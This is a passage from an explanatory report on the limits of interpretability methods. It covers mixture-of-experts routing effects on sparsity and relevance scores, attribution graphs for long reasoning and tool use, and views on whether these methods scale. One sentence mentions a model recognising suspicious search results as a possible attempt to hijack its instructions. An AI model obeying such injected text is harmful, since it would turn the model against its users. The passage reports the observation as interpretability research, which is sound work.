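where gₑ is the router's weight for expert e. If 8 of 128 experts run, as in Qwen3-30B-A3B, about 94% of the block's neurons contribute nothing on that token. A neuron that needed 10% of the running neurons would need only 0.6% of all of them. The model would look much sparser simply because the denominator had changed.

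Routing also complicates the relevance score. Suppose an expert runs on a fraction q of tokens, and one of its neurons has mean activation μ and variance v when it does. Leaving out the router's weight, the variance over all tokens is

qv + q(1 − q)μ²

With q at 1/16, μ at 2 and v at 1, 79% of the variance comes from the expert switching on and off. The score would rank this neuron highly even if its own activity carried little information. Ablation is also harder to interpret. If two experts have router scores of 2.1 and 2.0, removing an input that adds 0.2 to the first score can cause the second expert to be selected instead, which replaces thousands of neurons at once. A change that small would usually have little effect in a GPT-2 model.

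Long reasoning raises a different problem, because an attribution graph explains only one output token. Lindsey and colleagues studied internal steps that Haiku takes before it writes the next token. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers, and each becomes part of the input for the rest. To explain the answer, a researcher would have to find out which of those tokens affected it and why the model wrote them.

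The graphs also grow quickly with the length of the text. At Haiku's 235 active features per token, a 10-token text has 2,350 active features and about 2.8 million pairs that could be connected. A 10,000-token text has 2.35 million active features and 2.8 trillion pairs. Ameisen and colleagues have a version for long prompts that explores only the most influential nodes. This reduces the graph's size, but the method still explains one token at a time.

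When a model uses tools, part of the causal chain lies outside it. If a researcher changes a feature and the model writes a different search query, the search engine returns different text. The paired comparisons in most circuit studies require matching tokens, which the two runs no longer have. Replaying the original results would keep the runs aligned but remove the effect of the changed query. Reading methods are less affected, since they need only one run. With the Jacobian lens, researchers have seen a model treat suspicious search results as a possible attempt to hijack its instructions.

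### Grounds for optimism and for doubt

Lieberum and colleagues make the strongest claim that the methods carry over to larger models. Logit attribution, attention patterns and activation patching all worked on Chinchilla, which is more than 500 times the size of GPT-2 small. Ameisen and colleagues expect progress either from gradual improvements to replacement models or from a different way of dividing up the computation. They hope that better methods and new findings will each lead to more of the other.

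In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Fazl Barez and colleagues are more worried. They describe an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what researchers understand about how they do it, and warn that it could widen as models scale. In April 2025, weeks after Anthropic published the attribution graphs, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that people are right to be alarmed at how little developers understand their own systems. *Tracing Thought in Language Models* quotes the passage.

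The evidence for optimism comes mostly from finding components that affect a narrow behaviour, which the methods have done well at every model size tried. They have been less successful at explaining what the components mean and at covering everything a model does. Lieberum and colleagues call their results noisy and sometimes contradictory, and Haiku's transcoder left a larger error than the small model's. It is harder to tell whether understanding is falling behind as models grow, because the figure of one prompt in four has no equivalent for a smaller model.
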